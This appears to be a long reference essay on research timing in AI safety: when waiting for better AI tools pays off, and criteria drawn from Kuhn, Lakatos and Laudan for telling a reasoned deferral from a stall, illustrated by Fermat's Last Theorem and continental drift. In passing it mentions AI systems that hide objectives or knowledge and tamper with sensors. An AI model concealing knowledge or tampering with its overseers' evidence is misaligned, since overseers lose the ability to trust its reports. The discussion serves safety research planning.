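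In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that AI let them produce about four times as much. By October, estimates in informal polls had reached twelve times as much. Taken at face value, these figures imply a doubling every 4.4 months, close to the figure for task horizons. But Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff believed, and METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had answered with little effort, and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual workers do.

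Results on real work give more reason for caution. Naam believes they are falling further behind benchmark trends, and he calculates that AI systems reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Progress also depends on the kind of work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

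The assumption that research speed doubles every four months is therefore generous. It is still useful, because if waiting isn't worthwhile even when tools improve this quickly, it won't be when they improve more slowly.

### A two-year problem

The figures here are illustrative, not published estimates. If the speed of AI tools doubles every four months, the threshold falls from 26 months to 4/ln 2, or 5.8 months. Suppose a safety problem would take a team 24 months with today's tools. The best wait is 5.8·ln(24/5.8), or 8.2 months. The tools are then 4.2 times as fast, so the work takes 5.8 months and the team finishes at month 14.0. Waiting saves the team ten months, much more than it saves on the 41.2-month computing job.

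The result depends heavily on the assumptions, however.

| Plan for the 24-month problem | Month in which the team finishes |
|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's tools | 24.0 |
| Wait 8.2 months, then start | 14.0 |
| Wait 8.2 months, then find that the tools do not help | 32.2 |
| Start now and upgrade all the time | 9.5 |
| Wait 4.2 months, if the tools speed up only half the work | 22.0 |
| Start now with the half that they do not speed up | 13.5 |

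The third row shows the risk of waiting. Researchers disagree about how much AI tools help with safety work that is hard to check, and if a team waits and the tools don't help, it has lost eight months.

The fourth row weakens the case for waiting more, because in it the tools improve exactly as hoped. By month T, a team that starts now and switches to each better tool as it appears has done the equivalent of 5.8·(2^(T/4) − 1) months of work at today's pace. That reaches 24 at month 9.5, so the team finishes little more than a month after the team that waited has started. The early team's lead doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If upgrading is free, both teams have the same tools at any given moment, and the one that started earlier has already done some of the work.

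Waiting can be better only when starting now locks the team into old tools or uses up something it will need later. For example, a long computation may have to finish on the machine where it began, or a team may have built all its software around one model. Money is probably the most common constraint. A team that can pay six months of salaries and starts today will have done about 44% of the work when the money runs out, even if it always upgrades to the newest tools. If it waits 8.2 months before starting, the same money will last until the work is done.

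Deadlines work against waiting. If the answer is needed by month 12, the team that waits 8.2 months misses the date by two months. No other start date would save it, because month 14.0 is the earliest finish possible with a single set of tools. The team that starts now and upgrades is in time. (Missing a deadline matters less if half an answer is useful, or if somebody can move the deadline.)

The last two rows concern a problem that is half thinking and half coding, with AI speeding up only the coding. In this case, waiting saves just two months. But if the team spends the first year on the thinking, its tools are eight times as fast when it starts coding, and it finishes that half in six weeks. The team does better to defer only the coding than to defer the whole problem. This assumes that the thinking can come first, and often it can't, because people need experimental results to know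 what to think about.

A slower doubling time can delay the finish considerably while barely changing the best wait. At seven months, Anthropic's figure for the earlier trend, the best wait for a 24-month problem is 8.7 months instead of 8.2, and the team finishes at month 18.8 instead of 14.0. If research speed doubles more slowly than every 16.6 months, the team should start at once. For any steady rate of improvement, the best wait is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the time the job would take today, which is about nine months for a two-year problem. Someone who wants to put such a problem off for several years needs a different reason, for instance that the tool it requires does not exist.

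### Which work to do early

The waiting model treats all work alike, but some kinds of work stay useful longer than others. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds people should do first to prevent human extinction and comparable catastrophes.

Ord's reason for working later is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that policy mattered more or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools, which is the only one of these considerations that the waiting model includes. Ord thought it quite plausible that, for all these reasons together, specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth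 of the same research done later.

Ord weighed this against four reasons for working earlier. The first is course setting, since correcting a movement that is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. The second is self-improvement, such as training, which benefits the rest of a career. The third is growth, which is similar but can compound. Ord suggested that an early hour spent recruiting people could yield a hundred hours of work later. The fourth is serial depth, the number of stages that must happen in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

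He concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leave more of the research on specific risks until afterwards. He made exceptions for early research that served those purposes, for example by showing whether a risk was credible or winning academic respect for the subject.

This advice depended on Ord's inference that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. He based it on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Twelve years have passed since then. Even on his original timeline, the decade for building up the field ended in 2024, and it is now time for specific research.

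Many people now expect much less time than that, and a shorter horizon affects each consideration differently. If only five years remain, nearsightedness matters much less, because researchers can already study systems that are probably similar to the ones they worry about, and waiting four years for a clearer view would leave one year to use it. Course setting stays urgent because nobody will have time to correct a mistake later, but a year-long strategic review is hard to justify when it takes a fifth of the remaining time. Slow self-improvement loses most of its value, since a four-year doctorate leaves 26 years to use it when 30 remain but only one year when five remain.

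The argument from growth weakens most when time is short. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. If that rate held, the field would be more than 200 times as large after thirty years, though Ord expected growth to level off. After five years it would be only 2.5 times as large. Serial depth, the number of research stages that must be done in order, becomes more important. Research with six one-year stages could start 24 years from now and still finish within thirty years, but it can't finish within five unless AI tools shorten the stages. A five-year horizon therefore gives less reason to postpone research, or to recruit or train people instead of doing it.

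### What an earlier answer is worth

Even if a team could solve a problem sooner by starting today, the world may not need the answer sooner. Nick Bostrom made this point in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). The chapter opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that its winner could have done something important but didn't. Haggstrom (2014) quotes the passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* and largely defends it, though he is a mathematician himself.

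Bostrom measures a discovery's value by the benefit of having the answer earlier than we otherwise would. If someone proves a theorem that others would have proved ten years later, the world gains ten years' use of it. That may be worth a great deal if people use the answer at once or need it for other important and urgent work. Bostrom thinks many famous problems in mathematics and philosophy meet neither condition. Superintelligent machines, or people with enhanced minds, would be better at such "eternal questions", so he proposes leaving some of them to "our hopefully more competent successors" and working meanwhile to improve the chances of having such successors. In a footnote, he says that he means only some of the best minds, at the margin, and doesn't want everyone to give up pure mathematics.

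For much of AI safety, the same reasoning favours starting early. A method for keeping a powerful system correctable is very valuable if it exists before the system does, but may have almost no value afterwards. Finding it a month sooner could matter enormously if the system arrives in that month. Bostrom used the argument to draw talented people towards AI safety. To justify leaving a safety problem to future AI systems with this argument, someone would have to show that people can do without the answer until those systems exist.

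It isn't always clear which questions are eternal. In a discussion attached to *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, one participant argued that the hardest questions raised in the book are philosophical, above all what people mean by "value". If developers must answer that question before they can give a very powerful system its goals, philosophers working on it also face a deadline.

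Another objection is that skill at hard mathematics may not carry over to urgent work. A brilliant number theorist may make a mediocre safety researcher, and the world would then lose more in mathematics than it gained in safety. It is also hard to separate practical results from pure ones, because new mathematics often supplies the concepts people later need to state a practical problem at all. A reader of Haggstrom's post gave the example of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about a hundred years old that Google relied on to rank web pages. A fifty-year delay in proving it would have done no harm, but a two-hundred-year delay would have. The reader asked who could have judged in advance which results could wait.

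Haggstrom answered, correctly, that researchers have to set priorities under uncertainty whatever they do. Bostrom's advice seems sound for a problem that attracts researchers mainly because it is famously difficult. It is much less helpful for theory whose uses nobody can yet foresee, which probably includes some of the mathematics that AI safety may need.

### If everyone waits

Haggstrom also found a consequence of Bostrom's way of valuing discoveries that he called strange. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose the proof would have taken another ten years if neither group had worked on it. By Bostrom's measure, neither group's work was then worth anything by itself, because the other group would have delivered the proof just as early, yet together they brought it forward by a decade. The measure could also mislead people who are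 deciding what to work on. If each group had known about the other and stopped because its own contribution made no difference, nobody would have had the proof for another ten years.

People who wait for better tools can make the same mistake. In Gottbrath and colleagues' model, computers get faster whether or not the person waiting does anything. That assumption was reasonable in 1999, because chip makers had plenty of other customers. It is also reasonable for general AI tools, which companies will keep improving for commercial reasons, but it is doubtful for tools that mainly safety researchers want, such as a reliable test for hidden objectives.

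Suppose ten teams could each save three months with such a tool, and that building it would take one team six months. Together they would save 30 months for six months of work, but the team that built it would lose a net three months. Each team does best if another one builds the tool, so all ten may wait and it may never get built. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and the usual remedy is for someone, here a funder, to pay one team to build it.

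The Global Priorities Project also published Ord's essay, and readers of a copy on an online forum raised related points. One wrote that somebody eventually has to do the work, that hands-on research teaches things planning would not, and that a movement needs research to form around, since talk about research mostly attracts people who like to talk. Another wrote that the effect of early work depends on why a field grows. If the field grows over time regardless, people who solve the easy problems early mostly leave fewer of them for others, but if it grows because of work already done, early work makes all later work happen sooner. This reader thought AI safety was closer to the first case. If it is closer to the second, the loss from waiting is larger than any single team's calculation shows.

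If nobody is working on a problem, nobody may notice when it is time to stop waiting. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 29* found this partly reasonable for technical work at the time, but pointed out that an overcrowded Mars would be easy to notice, while the moment when AI safety work becomes feasible might not be. That moment could also come too late to act. The participant suggested that researchers who preferred to wait should set a return condition, such as an AI system passing a particular test or experts agreeing that human-level AI was a certain number of years away.

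## Criteria that separate a reasoned deferral from a stall

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes three ways a scientific crisis can end, one of which is that scientists postpone the problem that caused it. A crisis begins when a stubborn problem weakens scientists' confidence in their paradigm and they start to relax its rules. Sometimes the familiar methods solve the problem after all. Sometimes a new paradigm emerges, and scientists fight over whether to accept it. And sometimes even radical new approaches fail, and scientists conclude that nobody will solve the problem in the present state of their field. The problem is then, Kuhn writes, "labelled and set aside for a future generation with more developed tools".

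Kuhn's description of deferral is demanding. The scientists have already tried hard, they blame their tools rather than the question, and they label the problem so that others can find it again. Kuhn gives no example in that passage and moves on quickly, because he is mainly interested in revolutions.

He says more about awkward results that never cause a crisis. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point in its orbit nearest the Earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics, not the law. Astronomers were just as patient about a discrepancy in the motion of Mercury, which disappeared only when general relativity replaced Newton's theory. They could not have known beforehand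 that one problem needed better mathematics and the other needed new physics.

Kuhn thought that a scientist who stopped to examine every such anomaly would seldom get significant work done. He doubted there was a general rule for deciding which ones deserve attention, but he gave some typical reasons for pursuing one. An anomaly may contradict a basic principle or interfere with practical work, as errors in astronomy did with calendar design. New techniques can also make an old anomaly urgent. Eighteenth-century chemists had long been puzzled by the weights of reacting substances, and the puzzle became far more serious once they had learned to handle gases.

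### Shelving a problem without a paradigm

Kuhn's account depends on a community that can agree on what it is setting aside. He compared research during a crisis to research before a field has any paradigm, since the rules are loose in both, but he added that in a crisis people disagree about less and can state their disagreements more clearly. Alignment researchers don't have this advantage. A single group can still defer a problem and publish its reasons, but it can't do so on behalf of the field.

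Without a paradigm, researchers may not even know which tool they lack. The essay *mech interp lacks good paradigms* makes this complaint about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network. In its example, a researcher studies a component that responds both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and concludes that the component has several unrelated meanings. Both events raise the system's entropy, so the component has a single meaning, but a researcher who lacks the concept of entropy has no reason to think that anything is missing.

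Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm because it inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience. These include the ideas that a network represents things and that many neurons can share one representation. He is unhappy with this inheritance because neuroscientists have not made much progress on brains. He concedes that someone who regards the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

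His history of the field includes a good example of a delay. In 2016 researchers noticed that single neurons in artificial networks often respond to several unrelated things, and by 2018 some of them saw this as a serious obstacle. They made little concrete progress until 2022. Soon afterwards they adopted sparse dictionary learning, a method that splits a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Neuroscientists had been using it since 1996, so anyone who had deferred the problem on the grounds that no suitable tool existed would have been wrong.

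Sharkey thinks a new crisis began in 2025. Researchers still lack a satisfactory definition of a "feature", which is what the method should find. Larger dictionaries break features into smaller ones, which suggests that none of them is basic, and attempts to use the results for practical tasks have had mixed success. His own group takes apart a network's weights instead of its activity. He says this would resolve several of the difficulties in theory, but that the methods are not yet robust enough to show it in practice. Other researchers still do good work with the old approach. When he wrote, any of Kuhn's three endings was still possible.

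*What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, applies Kuhn to alignment as a whole and describes the turn towards experimental work around OpenAI's founding as a "partial paradigm shift". Paul Christiano had argued that people might build very capable AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and the essay accepts that events have supported him. It calls the shift partial because he failed to establish a defensible research strategy to go with the prediction. If the essay is right, alignment researchers got a better idea of what kind of system they would have to make safe, but not the tools that a paradigm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kuhn notes, should also supply.

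Researchers might also judge deferrals before their field has a paradigm. Kuhn held that scientists choose between rival frameworks by shared but imprecise values: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Navaie proposes turning these into norms for alignment research that an outsider could audit, for instance by having researchers keep a register of their uncertainties. He adds a sixth value, the margin of safety that remains under the worst plausible assumptions. Researchers who disagree about theory could still check whether a colleague had kept the register, but it is less clear whether they would agree on which assumptions are plausible.

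### When a research programme degenerates

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a sharper test of whether research is making progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members will not give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. It degenerates if the predictions stop or keep failing, and its members only explain things after they have happened.

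Newton's programme was progressive because it made successful predictions, such as Halley's prediction of when and where a comet would return. Lakatos's favourite example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrially developed society, then devised an explanation when it took place in Russia instead.

Lakatos thought researchers could defer a problem as long as their programme was progressive, meaning that their other work kept turning up new facts. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom contradicted itself, and Lakatos thought Bohr was right to put the contradiction into "temporary, ad hoc quarantine" and carry on.

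This criterion needs some adjustment for AI safety, where researchers are often trying to make a system behave well rather than to predict anything. The nearest equivalent is probably whether they can predict where a method will fail. If they can only explain each failure afterwards, their programme is in trouble.

*What just happened?* describes an argument that seems to have degenerated in this way. An overhang builds up when a resource for AI, such as computing power, accumulates faster than developers use it and could later be used all at once. Some people in AI safety argued that faster progress now would use up the easy gains and make later progress slower and less dangerous. According to the essay, they chose whichever input they wanted to speed up and assumed that a bottleneck in some other input would slow progress later. As others found reasons to speed up those other inputs too,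 the supposed bottleneck kept changing. The essay calls the argument unfalsifiable in a sense, because its defenders can always imagine a worse alternative history. This is one participant's hostile account of his colleagues' reasoning, but readers can check the pattern he describes without judging anyone's motives.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that Lakatos never said how long a programme may go without a success, so its members can always argue for waiting a bit longer. He argued that if scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. If they need not, they can use the standard to call a programme degenerating, but not to decide whether to abandon it.

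An example from Lakatos's own circle shows how risky it can be to judge a research programme. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with his encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain this rise, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers.

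Lakatos replied to Feyerabend that a philosopher's job is to appraise programmes, not to tell scientists what to do. In his view, people may stay with a degenerating programme, but they must publicly admit its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds no developed answer to the dilemma in his surviving letters and describes the matter as unresolved.

Lakatos's reply is more useful for judging deferrals than it looks. A public score can't force anyone to stop, but students choosing a supervisor and funders awarding grants can read it and act on it. The score fails when nobody outside the programme reads it, or when the programme's members write it themselves and leave out their defeats.

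Karl Popper's rule is stricter. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos reports Popper's view that intellectual honesty means stating precisely when one would be willing to give up one's position. This partly answers Feyerabend. A philosopher who imposed the same time limit on every science would be acting arbitrarily, but researchers who know their subject can set and announce their own limit.

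Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category. He calls a programme stagnant if it is neither progressing nor degenerating because nobody can currently test it. He means the word neutrally, so a stagnant programme in his sense is closer to a reasoned deferral than to stalled research. He sets four conditions. First, people in the field must agree that they have gone too long without experimental success to call it a pause. Second, no rival programme can be doing better. Third, the obstacle must lie outside the programme, for instance in the cost of an experiment, rather than in false predictions or a badly posed question. Fourth, the programme must be too important to abandon. His examples come from fundamental physics, where a theory may now wait longer than a scientific career for a decisive test, according to the philosopher Richard Dawid, whom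 he quotes.

Branahl sets no time limit either, and admits that Feyerabend's argument would defeat any limit he chose. His fourth condition is also rather weak, because it counts continued funding and new recruits as signs of a programme's value, and a stalled programme can have plenty of both. He also believes that only a lack of experimental evidence can make a programme stagnant. If theorists have data and can't explain them, he says, their theory is failing and they should change or discard it. This rule would count against agent foundations, where the missing tool is often a concept. It seems too harsh, since a missing concept can hold up research as effectively as a missing telescope. But nobody can estimate when a concept will be ready, as engineers can for a telescope.

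### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

Some of the disagreement between Lakatos and Feyerabend can be resolved by separating what scientists believe from what they work on. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as the best one available and relying on it, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. Laudan thought that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most, and the most important, problems so far, but that they can reasonably pursue a newer one that has solved little if it is now solving problems faster than its rivals.

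An AI company can reasonably pursue iterative alignment, the repeated checking and retraining of a model, because the method keeps producing better-behaved models. It doesn't follow that the company should accept the method as sufficient for a system that could do great harm. A deferral goes wrong when people treat steady results from their current work as a reason to accept that the postponed problem no longer matters.

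Laudan also thought that an unsolved problem usually doesn't count against any theory if no theory has solved it, since scientists may not even know which field it belongs to. For much of the nineteenth century, nobody could say whether Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, belonged to biology, chemistry or physics. Once physicists had explained it by the impact of molecules, it counted against theories of heat that made no use of molecules.

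Laudan's rule is sensible for comparing theories but would be a bad one for safety. If no existing method can reveal whether an AI system is hiding what it knows, then under his rule this failure gives no method an advantage over another. People who depend on the system are still in danger, so the unsolved problem has to count against using it, even if it doesn't count against any particular research programme.

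### Problems that nobody can attack

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, said in his 1986 talk "You and Your Research" that he and his colleagues there had never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Success at any of these would have made them rich and famous, but Hamming said they were not important problems because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them.

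Peter Medawar, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, made a similar point in the 1960s. He wrote that if politics is the art of the possible, research is "the art of the soluble". He thought good scientists take on the most important problems they believe they can solve, because their job is to solve problems, not just to wrestle with them.

Medawar and Hamming would have approved of Alice, Wentworth's imaginary student, who gave up on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They would probably have approved of Bob too, if his small results on debate mattered. Their advice is good for someone planning a career but less good for a field, because if every researcher follows it, nobody looks for ways to approach the problems that have no known approach. Unlike antigravity, an AI safety problem can also hurt people whether or not anyone knows how to approach it.

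Hamming's wording is unfortunate in this respect, because people have little reason to keep a problem in mind once they have decided it isn't important. But in the same talk he described a better practice. He said that most great scientists keep in mind ten or twenty important problems that they are still looking for a way to attack. When a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else and pursue it. These scientists have deferred their problems, but they know what would make them resume work.

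### Proof that the tools are missing

Anyone can claim that a problem is beyond present methods, but for one famous problem, computer scientists have proved that several large families of methods cannot solve it.

The question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a reasonable time. A very large sudoku belongs to NP because checking a completed grid is easy, but nobody knows a quick way to complete every such grid. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. They have been trying to prove it since the early 1970s.

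In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved the first barrier theorem. They imagined giving every computer an oracle, a box that instantly answers questions of some chosen kind. They found one oracle that would make P and NP equal and another that would make them different. Most of the methods then available for comparing complexity classes work the same way whichever oracle the computers have. Such a method would give the same answer with both oracles and be wrong for one of them, so it cannot settle whether P equals NP.

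Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a second barrier in the 1990s. Many researchers had been trying to show that small circuits, built from simple logical parts, can't solve some problem in NP. They typically looked for a property that a computer can test for efficiently and that most random functions have but no function computed by a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich showed that any such property would also let people distinguish random functions from the imitations that cryptographers use, and so break strong codes. If strong codes are possible, as nearly everyone believes, the strategy can't work, for a reason closely related to the difficulty researchers hoped to prove.

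By then other researchers had got around the 1975 barrier by translating logical formulas into polynomials and using algebra. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson defined an algebraic version of the magic boxes and showed that these newer methods can't settle the question either.

Together, the three theorems give researchers an unusually good reason to postpone the P versus NP question, because they identify which methods fail and why. They also help researchers screen new ideas quickly, since a proof that would work equally well with any magic box must contain a mistake. They don't show that the question has no answer, and the second theorem depends on an unproved assumption about codes. But they do show what new methods need to overcome. Since about 2001, Ketan Mulmuley, Milind Sohoni and others have been developing an approach based on geometry and symmetry that they hope will avoid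 the barriers.

Claims that an AI safety problem is out of reach usually rest on weaker evidence. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper about how training data shape what a network learns, considers the objection that researchers may never understand networks well enough and should work on guardrails and policy instead. It concedes that the understanding needed for safety may well be intractable, but replies that a form of sparse dictionary learning has already found rich structure in language models, and that scientists have overcome barriers that seemed hopeless, as when they learned about the insides of stars.

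Neither reply is very strong. A few months later, Sharkey listed the many difficulties that this same method had left unsolved, and stories about barriers that fell don't show how many held. The pessimists have no proof either. Wentworth's point about sensor tampering is probably closer to a barrier than a general appeal to difficulty is. Like the theorems, it rules out a whole class of methods, in this case those that rely only on readings the AI system can control, and it suggests that a better method would need evidence the system can't control. It is much less exact than the theorems, however, because nobody has specified which real systems would have that much control.

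### Six questions

These ideas suggest six questions to ask about any postponed problem. The combination is this reference's own. None of the questions is about motives, so they apply equally to a researcher who thought carefully before postponing a problem and to one who shied away from it and found a reason afterwards.

| Question | Where it comes from | When people can answer it |
|---|---|---|
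| 1. Has anyone named the missing tool and explained why present tools fail? | Kuhn's third ending, Hamming, and the P versus NP barriers | Beforehand |
| 2. Is anyone building it? | Kuhn's "more developed tools", and the free-rider problem among people who wait | Beforehand, though nobody can be sure that the tool will work |
| 3. Is there a return condition, and is someone watching for it? | Popper's rule about honesty, and Hamming's list of ten or twenty problems | Beforehand |
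| 4. Does the problem stay on record at full strength? | Kuhn's label and Lakatos's public score | At any time, by comparing old and new statements of the problem |
| 5. Does the interim work produce results that bear on the problem? | Lakatos on new facts and Laudan on the rate of progress | Mostly in hindsight |
| 6. Can people afford to wait? | The arithmetic of timing, and Navaie's margin of safety | Only as an estimate until the wait is over |

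In a stall, people describe the missing tool in terms vague enough to fit any problem, such as "better theory" or "more capable models". A good answer to the first question explains how existing methods fail, including those from neighbouring fields. For example, the interpretability researchers who lacked a way to deal with neurons of mixed meaning would have benefited from asking a neuroscientist. People can answer this question on the day they postpone a problem, although it may take years to discover that the answer was wrong.

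On the second question, a stall typically occurs when everyone in a field expects someone else to supply the tool. This matters most for tools that only safety researchers want. If the answer is "no", luck may still produce a solution, but researchers can't plan on it. For a long time, physicists could not reconcile Newton's theory with the measured speed of sound. According to Kuhn, the solution came unexpectedly from experiments on heat done for a quite different purpose.

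A return condition is useless if nobody can tell when it has been met. This is true of vague conditions, such as "when the field is more mature," and of precise ones that nobody is assigned to check. Shah and colleagues only half answered the third question when they postponed goal drift, because they called for monitoring but named no result that would reopen the problem. Even a precise condition can be the wrong one. The chemists' experience with gases suggests that researchers should also revisit a postponed problem whenever their techniques change a lot, even if the condition hasn't been met.

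The fourth question is whether a weaker problem has replaced the original. This can happen gradually, as each new paper weakens the problem statement a little, until people are working on ELK without sensor tampering and still calling it ELK. Anyone can check for this by comparing the earliest statement with the latest. Some changes are legitimate, and Thornley, for example, narrowed the shutdown problem openly. The test is whether the stronger version remains on record, with a reason for each change. A register of uncertainties like Navaie's would help. *What Is AI Safety?* points out that the field's boundaries affect which concerns institutions discuss at all, so care in drawing them would help too. A problem defined as belonging to another field may not be recorded anywhere.

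The fifth question is the hardest to answer early. In a stall, researchers mostly repair their own methods, and the repairs lead to papers about further repairs. But useful work can look exactly like this up close. Sparse dictionary learning had faults, and researchers published many papers on fixing them. Whether that work was useful depends on whether the method turns out to reveal what models are thinking. Sometimes even a decade of hindsight isn't enough to tell, as Urbach found. It helps if researchers say publicly beforehand what result they would expect within, say, two years if the interim work bears on the postponed problem, so that others can see if they were wrong.

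In AI safety, the sixth question can override the others, though philosophers of science had little reason to ask it because the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit endangered nobody. Suppose someone proved a barrier theorem for ELK, as good as those for P versus NP, and a well-funded group was building the tool needed to get around it. Researchers would then have excellent reasons to stop attacking ELK directly. But those reasons would not make it any safer for a company to release a dangerous system in the meantime, and the proof would be a reason to delay the release. The signs of a stall here are that nobody has estimated how long the wait may last or what could go wrong during it, or that people keep extending the deadline as it approaches.

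Adding the six answers up into a score would not be sensible. A team that fails the third or fourth question can fix this in an afternoon by writing down a return condition and the original problem. A team that can't say what tool it lacks has a more serious difficulty, and may need to do more work on the problem to find out. The first four questions are also fairly easy to satisfy on paper. A company could name a tool, give a small grant to someone building it, appoint a person to watch for a return condition, and file the problem in its original wording, all with little intention of going back. The questions are therefore worth asking again every year or so, when there is interim work to look at and less time left to wait.

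## Scientific problems that waited for their tools

Historians know how some old deferrals turned out, so these cases can test the six questions. In the four cases here, somebody postponed work on a theorem, the cause of continental drift, the growth of embryos or the origin of life. Two of the waits ended in a solution, one ended in a partial solution, and one continues.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

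In 1637 the French lawyer Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. He added that he had a marvellous proof, but that the margin was too narrow for it.

By the middle of the nineteenth century, mathematicians knew they were struggling to prove Fermat's Last Theorem because they had to use larger systems of numbers, in which unique factorization can fail. An ordinary whole number breaks into primes in only one way, as 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, but in a system that includes √−5, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Ernst Kummer studied this failure in great detail and proved the theorem for many exponents, including every prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Others refined his methods, but by the late twentieth century most professionals had stopped thinking about the problem, as Andrew Wiles recalls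 in Raussen (2016), *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles*.

Andrew Wiles found Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book when he was ten, and worked on it through school and college. He put it aside when he began research at Cambridge in the mid-1970s because, as he says in NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, "the only techniques we had to tackle it had been around for 130 years". He had also seen distinguished mathematicians fail to prove it. His supervisor, John Coates, suggested that he work instead on elliptic curves, which are equations that set y² equal to a cubic expression in x. Neither of them knew that these curves would matter to Fermat's problem.

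Gerhard Frey made the connection in 1985. He used a hypothetical solution to aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ to write down the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), and suggested that this curve was too strange to exist. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that it would contradict the modularity conjecture, which links every elliptic curve with rational coefficients to a more structured object called a modular curve. Proving enough of that conjecture would therefore also prove Fermat's theorem.

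When Wiles heard the news, he went back to the problem. He worked on it in private for seven years and announced a proof in June 1993. A colleague then found an issue that led Wiles to an error in the proof. His autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize dates the repair to September 1994, after help from his former student Richard Taylor. Wiles had been away from the problem for about eleven years before he returned to it, and solving it took him another eight.

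The problem was still hard after Ribet's result, because nobody knew how to approach the modularity conjecture either. But that conjecture was central to number theory, so partial results on it would be worth having even without a full proof, which was not true of work on Fermat's equation alone. The problem had become do-able in Fujimura's terms, because a mathematician could now spend years on it without risking a career.

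Wiles also benefited from the mathematics he did while he waited. Five years into the work, he reduced the problem to a type of question he had studied at Harvard during the years he ignored Fermat.

### Continental drift

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that continents move sideways. Much of his evidence was familiar. The coasts of Africa and South America match, and similar fossils and rock formations appear on both sides of the ocean. Many European geologists explained this by supposing that old land connections had sunk beneath the sea. But gravity measurements showed that the ocean floor consists of denser rock than the continents, which float in it, so continental land could hardly sink. Wegener proposed instead that the continents had once been a single mass that split apart. *Die Entstehung der Kontinente* (Wegener,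 1912) compared the rock beneath the continents to pitch, which shatters under a hammer but, given enough time, flows under its own weight.

Alfred Wegener could not say what moved the continents, and he deferred the question, writing that the time did not yet seem ripe for an analysis of the causes. He still proposed a test of drift itself, asking colleagues to treat it as a working hypothesis until exact astronomical measurements of position had shown that the continents were still moving.

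By 1929, Wegener had suggested two forces that might move the continents, one from the Earth's rotation and one from tides, but he knew that both were too weak, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*. "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared," he wrote in the last edition of his book, as quoted by Today in Science History.

Most American geologists rejected continental drift itself as well as its proposed causes. They thought they already knew whether continents move, so they had not deferred the question. In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes rejects as false the usual explanation that they dismissed drift because it had no mechanism. Geologists on both sides of the Atlantic seriously debated several mechanisms. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the layer beneath the crust, and that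 these currents carry the continents along. Many geologists at the time thought he had found the cause, and scientists now accept roughly this explanation.

Oreskes blames older commitments instead. American geologists believed in weighing several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have picked his theory first and looked for evidence afterwards. Drift also clashed with the particular account of how mountains float that American surveyors had used with great success. It also implied that the present was a poor guide to the past, which threatened the way geologists interpreted the rock record. She developed the argument at book length in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999).

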